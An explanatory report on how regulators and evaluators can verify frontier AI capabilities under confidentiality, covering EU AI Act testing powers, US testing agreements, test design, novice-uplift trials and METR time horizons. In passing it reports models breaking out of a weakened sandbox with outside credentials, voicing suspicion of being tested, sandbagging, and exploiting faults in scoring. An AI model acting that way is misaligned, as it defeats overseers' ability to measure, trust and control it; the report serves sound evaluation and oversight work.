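# How to verify what AI systems can do without full transparency

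## What is to be verified, and what stays confidential

Verifying the capabilities of an AI system means establishing what it can and cannot do, using evidence that people outside the company that built it can rely on. The systems in question are general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Regulators care most about a few abilities, such as whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a protected network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of the promises in these frameworks depend on what a model can do. For example, a company promises to tighten its security and restrict a model's use if the model gives novices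 real help with biological weapons.

The company that trains a model is its developer. It holds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model. An evaluator is a person or body, public or private, that tests a model it did not develop. An evaluation is a planned test of capabilities or behaviour, and an audit is a broader independent check of a developer's claims against evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" only for confirming that a particular claim is true. In this narrow sense, an outsider can verify that a model scored 12% on a test and still learn very little about what the model can do.

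### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability is something a model can do when a competent user tries to get it done. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition from Harding and Sharadin, by which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". "Reliably" excludes lucky successes, and "if it tried" means that a system can have a capability without displaying it, just as a chess player who loses on purpose can still play chess. Propensity is what a model tends to do of its own accord in a given situation. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can obtain from the model.

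One recent release illustrates capability, propensity and safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different protections. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the company's test results. In a test of capability, Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published software flaws. To measure propensity, Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where escape was usually the only way to finish the task. Mythos used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. An earlier model, Mythos 5, did so in 39%, so the lower figure probably reflects restraint rather than inability, although the newer model also voiced suspicion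 that it was being tested unusually often, which makes the result harder to interpret. Fable differs in its safeguards, which use filters to block high-risk requests and have an older, weaker model answer instead.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) faults many propensity tests for confusing propensity with capability, or with refusals, when the test situations differ in difficulty. A model that never completes a cyberattack may be unable to, disinclined to, or stopped by a filter, and a regulator should respond differently in each case. A filter can fail, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without it. Capability therefore determines how much harm the model could do if neither its propensities nor its filters prevented it. But capability alone does not predict behaviour, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) stresses, so the European Union's code of practice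 for general-purpose AI also covers propensities.

A model also differs from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other software. Filters can make a system weaker than the bare model by holding back some answers, and tools can make it much stronger by letting the model run code and correct its own mistakes. A test result therefore applies only to the combination that the evaluator tested.

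### Why the developer does not fully know either

A developer knows more than outsiders about what its model can do, because it has test results, training records and unreleased versions that nobody else has seen, but its knowledge is incomplete. Engineers do not write a model's abilities into it. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights by small amounts so that its outputs score better against an objective, such as predicting the next word, and abilities that help with that objective develop along the way. The trained model has billions or trillions of weights, with any one ability spread across a great many of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and that methods for interpreting a model's inner workings rely on strong simplifying assumptions.

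Developers therefore learn what their models can do much as outsiders do, by testing them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described a test in which its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The test used harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The company had not explicitly trained its models for this task, yet they outperformed specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. In 2025, several developers added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

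Full disclosure would therefore not be enough to establish what a model can do. Nobody can tell from reading a model's weights whether it can plan a cyberattack. A regulator with a complete copy of the weights could run the model, alter it and test it without the developer's filters, but would still have to do the testing. A model's abilities also depend on more than its weights. The same model achieves more with better tools or more computing time per question, and people keep finding new ways to use it after release.

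Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, points to an OpenAI model that solved ten open mathematical problems and produced machine-checkable proofs, which anyone can download and check within minutes. No comparable proof exists that a model cannot help build a weapon. One confirmed success shows that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot means ruling out success with every prompt, tool and budget a determined user might bring.

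### What each side has reason to hide

Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. The developer and the evaluator both keep secrets, each to prevent a different harm.

| Secret | Usual holder | What a leak makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Thieves run a full copy, strip out its safeguards and keep it for good |
| Architecture (the model's internal design) | Developer | Rivals save years of research; attackers tailor attacks to the design |
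| Training methods and data | Developer | A rival builds a similar model; an attacker learns which data to poison |
| Hidden instructions, filters, server details | Developer | Attackers learn which defences to get round and where to break in |
| Results of safety tests | Both | Readers learn the model's known weaknesses |
| Test questions and answers | Evaluator | The questions enter training data, and scores stop measuring ability |
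| Hazardous or classified test content | Evaluator or government | Readers gain weapons knowledge, or learn what a state knows and fears |

Most of the developer's rows follow *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), who worked with 39 experts at RUSI, a British defence and security institute, with Google's support. They call their risk ratings indicative, and some of the threats they list are still hypothetical, but others have happened. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Leaks can also happen without a break-in through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this.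 Any access that is good enough for testing therefore exposes something the developer wants to keep confidential.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies withhold details of their training data to protect intellectual property and security, but that this secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a confidentiality claim is made in good faith or in bad faith.

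On the evaluator's side, an American executive order provides for a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered". Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, wants a public set of tests alongside the classified one. He answers the objection that published tests show adversaries what to evade by saying that cryptographers publish their algorithms and that people trust them because of this openness. The comparison works less well for test questions than for test methods. A published cipher stays safe because its users keep their keys secret, and a test's questions are the closest equivalent to a key. An evaluator can publish how it builds and scores a test and still keep the questions secret.

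Testing can expose either side's secrets to the other. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's computers, the developer can record them. If the developer sends its weights to the evaluator, the developer has to trust the evaluator's security for as long as the copy exists. One attempt to avoid this problem uses secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected parts of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read.

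### Four questions a check must answer

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model cannot break into a company's network without expert help, and cites a low score on a security test as evidence.

One thing to verify is whether the evaluator tested the right thing. A multiple-choice quiz on security terms would provide little evidence of the ability to carry out an attack, and models can sometimes pick correct options through shortcuts. *Position* (2025) calls for evaluations to rest on an explicit theory of capability and for evaluators to state in advance what a higher score is supposed to mean. An average over mixed tasks is a different quantity from an estimate of mastery of one skill, even if both are percentages. Which system was tested matters as much as the test's content, since a score for the filtered product does not describe the model inside it.

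A low score may mean that the evaluator failed to draw out the model's full ability. A few plain prompts with no tools and a short time limit show what a casual user would get, but a patient attacker will do better. The score might also be low because of sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms on the test, either on its own or because its developer arranged it.

Verification should cover whether the test was run and reported faithfully. The developer might have supplied a different version of the system from the one it sells, or the evaluator might have left out the runs that went badly. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information seldom reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld unwelcome findings. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use their confidential information.

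Even a careful test does not help a regulator if outsiders have no reason to believe the result. The regulator may never see the weights or the test questions, and the public certainly will not. They need other grounds for trust, such as the evaluator's independence and competence, or technical evidence that the test ran as described. Similarly, investors do not read a company's ledgers but rely on an auditor who has.

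### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a test result that misses a capability the model has. One could easily have arisen with Anthropic's June 2026 launch. The company ran its cyberattack tests on Fable 5 with the filters set to block, and Fable made no progress on them. Mythos 5, the same model without those filters, had by the company's account the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world. An evaluator who had access only to the public product and didn't try to get past the filters would have recorded a zero in that setting. With the filters in their normal setting, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, so the score would have largely reflected the capabilities of Opus 4.8.

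A false positive is a finding that a model has a capability it lacks in practice. This usually happens because the test questions were in the model's training data and it reproduces the answers, or because the test is much tidier than the real task.

A false negative lets a developer release a dangerous model with protections designed for a weaker one, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. A false positive delays a useful product, costs the developer money needlessly and makes the regulator less credible the next time it raises an alarm. Caution also makes models less useful to users. Anthropic knowingly set Fable 5's filters so broadly that they caught harmless requests, and most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model.

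Some arithmetic shows how much a clean result is worth. Say a regulator puts the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 30% before any test. The test detects the ability 70% of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%.

If more thorough testing raises the detection rate to 95%, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has the dangerous ability to about 2.3%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a missed danger does harm M and a needless restriction does harm R, restricting the model does less expected harm whenever the remaining chance exceeds R / (R + M). With M twenty times R, the threshold is about 4.8%, so the regulator should restrict the model after a clean result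 on the weaker test but clear it after a clean result on the stronger one. These figures are invented, and a regulator will seldom know the real detection rate. Still, the calculation shows why a developer that "cannot rule out" an ability may sensibly add protections without having found it, and why a report of a clean result needs to show how hard the evaluator tried.

### The order of the work

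An evaluator first needs the right to carry out a check, which comes from a law or an agreement with the developer. Someone then has to turn the wording of a rule into a claim precise enough for a test to refute. The claim determines how much access the evaluator needs, from sending prompts to inspecting the weights. The evaluator uses that access to draw out the most the model can do and to look for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also has to confirm that the model under test is the one in use. If neither side will share its secrets, secure enclaves or cryptographic proofs may still allow parts of the work to go ahead. The developer's internal records and staff can also supply evidence that no outside test produces. The regulator then judges the evaluator and its report. In practice, these steps don't always happen in this order, because an evaluator that gets less access than it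 asked for may have to go back and narrow the claim.

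## What regulators can require, and who carries out the test

An evaluator's right to test a model comes either from a law or from the developer's consent. The European Union can order developers to open general-purpose models to testing and can fine those that refuse. The US federal government and the United Kingdom test models by agreement with developers. California and New York have laws on the most advanced models that require developers to publish and report information, but don't give the state the right to run its own tests.

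| Arrangement | Who can insist on a test | Who runs it | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, if it has grounds | The Commission or experts it appoints | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Nobody, but signatories promise outside tests | Evaluators the developer engages | No separate fine, but the developer must show in another way that it obeys the Act |
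| US testing agreements | Nobody | Government evaluators | None |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Security agencies | None |
| Company pledge, September 2026 | Nobody | An outside auditor or evaluator | None |
| California and New York laws | Nobody | The developer | Fines for failing to publish or report, not for refusing a test |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | The institute | None |

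### The European Union's power to test

The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of general-purpose models, and the Commission acts through its AI Office. In the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that developers have to keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. Article 92 lets it test the model. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw the model.

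Suppose again that a developer claims its model cannot break into a company's network without expert help. The Commission could ask for the test records behind the claim, and could fine the developer for a misleading answer. To test the model itself, the Commission needs one of two grounds. Either the documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complies with the Act, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts would be an obvious reason to investigate, but the Commission can act without one. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and the request for access must state its reasons and a deadline. Article 92 therefore does not require every model to be tested before release.

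Article 101 sets the fine for developers that fail to give access, whether intentionally or through negligence. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with an annual turnover below €500 million. For a company that takes in €20 billion a year, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A developer might accept that to protect a launch, so the power to take a model off the market is probably the greater threat.

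The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. Models already on the market at the first date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office says it prefers to start with technical talks with developers and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

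Article 92 itself is vague about access. It mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which software sends requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, is more specific. It lets the Commission ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a developer cannot provide a connection too slow for a serious test.

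The regulation also protects the evaluator's questions by allowing the Commission to order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the session. The Commission would still need a way to check that the developer had done so.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. That flexibility helps because the field is small and many experienced evaluators got their experience by working with developers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. The Commission can choose from a standing list or appoint members of the scientific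 panel directly. The developer may object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds on first inspection that a developer has broken the Act, and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market.

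The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change these powers over models. The Commission's text of 27 July 2026 marks the amended passages, and there are none in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101. The Omnibus did change the supervision of AI systems. Article 75 now makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would cover ChatGPT. The new Article 75a, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, lets the AI Office's officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff about those systems. It does not let them enter an office in California. The AI Office therefore has wider powers to inspect a chatbot than to inspect the model inside it, although inspecting the chatbot may well turn up evidence about the model.

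### What developers promise under the EU code

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but lets them run the evaluations themselves. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI; 2025) provides for outside evaluators. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign must show this by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed.

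Signatories to the Code promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test their models, with two exemptions. First, a developer can skip the outside test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed a full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant quick tests and must create no new route to harm. A model that clearly advances the state of the art cannot meet these conditions, so the exemption mostly helps developers of smaller or derivative models. Second, a developer can skip the outside test if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

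The Code calls for these evaluators to have "adequate" access, which includes, "as appropriate", the model's internal values, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "appropriate" access and objects that the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. The Code does name kinds of access, but it leaves the developer to judge which of them a given test needs. Some proposals try to fill this gap by matching levels of access to kinds of test.

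The Code is more definite about time, and gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. Evaluators often get much less. According to NPR, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model, but that it received four. SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment to fit. OpenAI has signed the Code, but the short testing period does not prove a breach. The 20 days are an example and not a fixed minimum, so the Code does not guarantee evaluators that much time, and OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to meet its promise.

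After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to train on the evaluators' inputs, take legal action against evaluators who follow basic rules, or delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These terms matter to an evaluator almost as much as access, since a developer that can veto publication controls what regulators and the public learn. Signatories must also send the AI Office a report describing the access each outside evaluator received and including at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test.

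### Testing by agreement in the United States

The US government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests models under agreements with developers, first with OpenAI and Anthropic and later with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the time it announced the later agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

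Two features of these agreements make the tests more informative than any an outsider could run on the public product. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so a refusal is less likely to hide an ability. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government specialists can use questions they could not send to a company's servers. But the number of evaluations does not show how long each one took or what it found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary, so the terms can change with the government's priorities.

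President Trump added a second scheme, limited to cyber capabilities, on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Agencies must build a classified test and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and the security of military networks, decides which models cross it. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence or pre-approval.

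Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that agencies finished the detailed framework by their August deadline. The White House went through it with the companies on 4 August and, according to Fortune (2026), had no plans to publish it. Two days later, Fortune reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. Three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico account cited by Fortune. Companies often comment on draft rules, but the public can normally compare the draft with the final text. Here outsiders cannot check which models count, what the companies agreed to provide, or whether one of them later declined.

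The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an arrangement in which the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would add a step to a review that lasts at most 30 days, but it would let someone other than the NSA check the classified test without making its questions public.

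In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a pledge that President Trump presented after meeting them. According to NPR, the companies will monitor their systems' capabilities and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could keep that promise without any outsider testing a model, because a review of safety practices may check only whether the company follows its own procedures. The pledge includes Meta, which did not join the EU code.

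### State laws, Britain and Australia

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The largest of them must publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which third parties were involved. A company that used no outside evaluator can comply by disclosing that. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

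New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and higher fines for repeat violations. Neither law lets state officials demand access to a model or requires an independent capability test. Both still help evaluators, because outsiders can check the claims that developers publish, and publishing a false claim is legally risky.

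In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models before and after release. Its technical staff is comparable to CAISI's, but no statute requires developers to give it access. Australia has proposed making evaluations mandatory, which would move it from the British approach towards the European one.

### Compulsory or voluntary testing

Supporters of compulsory testing argue that a voluntary scheme fails where a regulator needs it most, because a developer that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to stay away, or to offer so little time that the evaluator finds nothing. The Congressional Research Service lists the risk that developers will stay away among the weaknesses of Executive Order 14409, along with criteria that may be too narrow and a review that may be too short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that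 studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this happens because companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that can be replaced or shut out next time is badly placed to insist on more time. Kokotajlo called for laws that require third-party evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

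A legal requirement could also increase the supply of evaluators. The European think tank interface argued that the EU code should require third-party assessment unless a four-week search finds nobody qualified, because new organisations will not enter the market without some certainty of work. The final Code comes close to this, but also exempts models similar to one already judged safe.

One objection is that a law can compel access but cannot supply a good test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If legislators fix a method now, developers may do only the required minimum, and a weak test may gain official approval. This is a serious objection to writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one to guaranteeing evaluators access, time and the right to publish, which they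 need whatever method they use. The EU's rules leave the choice of method open.

The political argument for voluntary testing is that a compulsory review could delay useful products and burden small companies more than large ones. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order* reported that President Trump put off signing an earlier version of his order because he feared it would get "in the way" of America's lead over China. The practical argument is that CAISI has obtained unreleased models without their safeguards and tested them in classified settings, all without a statute. Engineers who expect help from a government evaluator may also volunteer a problem that they would hide from an investigator who could fine them.

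But the delay depends on how long a test takes, not on whether it is compulsory. The voluntary order already allows up to 30 days, longer than the 20 business days in the EU code. Companies may also be cooperating partly because of the government's other powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which gives its rivals good reason to cooperate. Companies can also stop cooperating, and if the terms are secret, the public would not know.

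The case for some compulsion is stronger than the case for a purely voluntary scheme when a regulator has to rely on a developer's claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, because a voluntary scheme lets the developer limit how hard anyone can test that claim. The Commission talks to developers first and keeps its powers in reserve, which could preserve much of the cooperation that CAISI enjoys, provided developers believe the Commission would use those powers. Even with a right of access, evaluators need to know what to test. Executive Order 14409 asks for an assessment of "advanced cyber capabilities", and somebody has to decide what a model must do to have them.

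## Turning a rule into a claim that can be tested

"Advanced cyber capabilities" could describe a model that writes a convincing fraudulent email or one that breaks into a bank's computer systems on its own, so the phrase is too vague for any test result to contradict. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually turn such a phrase into a test. They work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for the harmful ones), try to get the model to do them, and take a precaution if it can. A regulator also needs a pass mark. Without one, the regulator and the developer could disagree about whether one success in fifty tries shows that the model has the capability.

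### The intrusion claim

The hypothetical developer from earlier says its new model cannot break into a company's network without expert help. The regulator asks for something more definite, and they agree on the claim that the model cannot complete a multi-hour network-intrusion exercise unaided. Even this claim needs more detail before anyone can test it.

| Part of the claim | What the two sides agree |
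|---|---|
| Harm | Someone with no hacking skills uses the model to steal a company's customer records |
| Steps towards it | Find the machines on the network, break into one, steal passwords, move to other machines, reach the database, copy the records out |
| Task | Do all of this on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled person about 15 hours |
| Conditions | Safeguards off, standard hacking tools, up to 100 million tokens per attempt, no human help after the opening instruction |
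| Pass mark | The claim stands if the model gets the records out in fewer than 5% of attempts |
| Decision | If the claim stands, general release; if it fails, approved users only and tighter security for the weights |

A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. The exercise resembles a real one called The Last Ones, which appears in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected database in 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. It gets five attempts, with token budgets of up to 100 million.

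The milestones are worth recording even when they don't count towards the pass mark. A model that reaches eight of the nine has not stolen anything, but a user with modest skills might be able to complete the theft. Barnett and Thiergart mention "yellow lines" as well as red ones, and a regulator could use the milestones this way. For example, reaching the seventh could trigger further tests, and reaching the ninth could trigger restrictions.

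"Unaided" is the word most likely to cause an argument later. *RangeFactory* (2026) ran four AI attackers against 1,148 simulated networks and varied how much they knew at the start. Giving them the target services and the published flaws in those services raised the success of all four substantially. A complete novice couldn't supply that list, but a petty criminal with a scanning program might. Adding many irrelevant machines to the network cut success by about 10 percentage points. A developer can therefore get a lower score from the same model by choosing a large network and withholding all hints, and this breaks no rule unless the regulator has specified the network size and the information the model receives.

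### Choosing the kind of test

Evaluators have four main kinds of test to choose from, and the cheap ones show less.

| Kind of test | Cost | What a good score shows | What a poor score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low once experts have written it; hours to run | The model knows the facts | Whether it could look up what it doesn't know |
| Agent task | Days or weeks, and often billions of tokens | The model can do the work in a simulation | Whether better tools or a larger budget would change the result |
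| Expert probing | Days of specialists' time for each model | The model can do what the expert got out of it | Whether another expert would have got more |
| Controlled trial | Months, with dozens or hundreds of participants | People do better with the model than without it | Whether the trial was too small to detect the benefit |

The intrusion claim is about what a model does alone, so an agent task fits it best. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that isolated hacking puzzles and single software flaws are not enough, because a real attack is a series of operations, and a model can be good at each one and still lose track of the overall attack. In its tests, some models could find and exploit weaknesses but often failed at the steps that follow a break-in.

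Testing models on agent tasks is slow for practical reasons. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, starts about 1,000 runs for each model it tests on software tasks. In theory the runs take a day, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the work takes at least one or two weeks because the computing set-up breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model earned its score or exploited a fault in the scoring.

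Expert probing is the least standardised option. A specialist works with the model for days and changes approach whenever something looks promising, so it is a good way to find abilities nobody thought to test. Because so much depends on the specialist, a failure to find anything is hard to interpret and harder to repeat. Expert probing works well alongside an agent task, because someone who reads the failed attempts may notice that the model would have reached the database if it hadn't mistyped one command.

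### A trial with laboratory novices

When the feared harm involves a person using the model, the most direct test is to give the model to some people and not to others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

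The participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The work took place in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

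The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

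Finer measures, however, favored the AI group. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of it succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A regulator could use this to doubt a claim that the models of 2025 tripled a novice's chances, but not to support a claim that they gave no help.

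Models of the same period outscored experts on written biology tests, and Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between those scores and the novices' results. Novices may be unable to spot a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. They may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in hands-on work that is hard to explain in text. Either way, a claim that a model helps people has to specify which people.

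A cheaper design uses only tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a science background for written questions and 47 with science training and some programming for longer computer tasks. This is quicker and safer than a laboratory trial, but it can't test whether people can do the physical work, such as keeping cells alive. The laboratory trial can, but it is slow. Its results appeared six months after the last session, and developers have since released several generations of models. No regulator can wait for such a trial before each release, so its best use may be to show how well a good score on a cheap test predicts success in real laboratory work.

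### Time horizons

A score of 60% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed measuring models in units of human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully in 50% of attempts.

To compute it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then gets six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time t, which can be written as

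p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1 (both invented), the model should succeed at a 15-hour task 73% of the time, and its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of 10 hours or less. A horizon of 40 hours does not mean that the model works for 40 hours, since models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do.

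The method needs tasks that the model fails, because without them no data constrain the far end of the curve. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, it had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from about 3 to 12 hours. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the range was 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. In a progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged collection "nearly saturated", and by May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

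In November 2026, METR published a revised version with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind these figures are estimates, partly because having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of paid work.

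The update also includes tasks without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results give little reason to expect models to be bad at hacking, because break-ins are checkable: a model can usually tell whether a password worked.

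Statisticians have found the trend more reliable than any single estimate in it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that the scale is uneven. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

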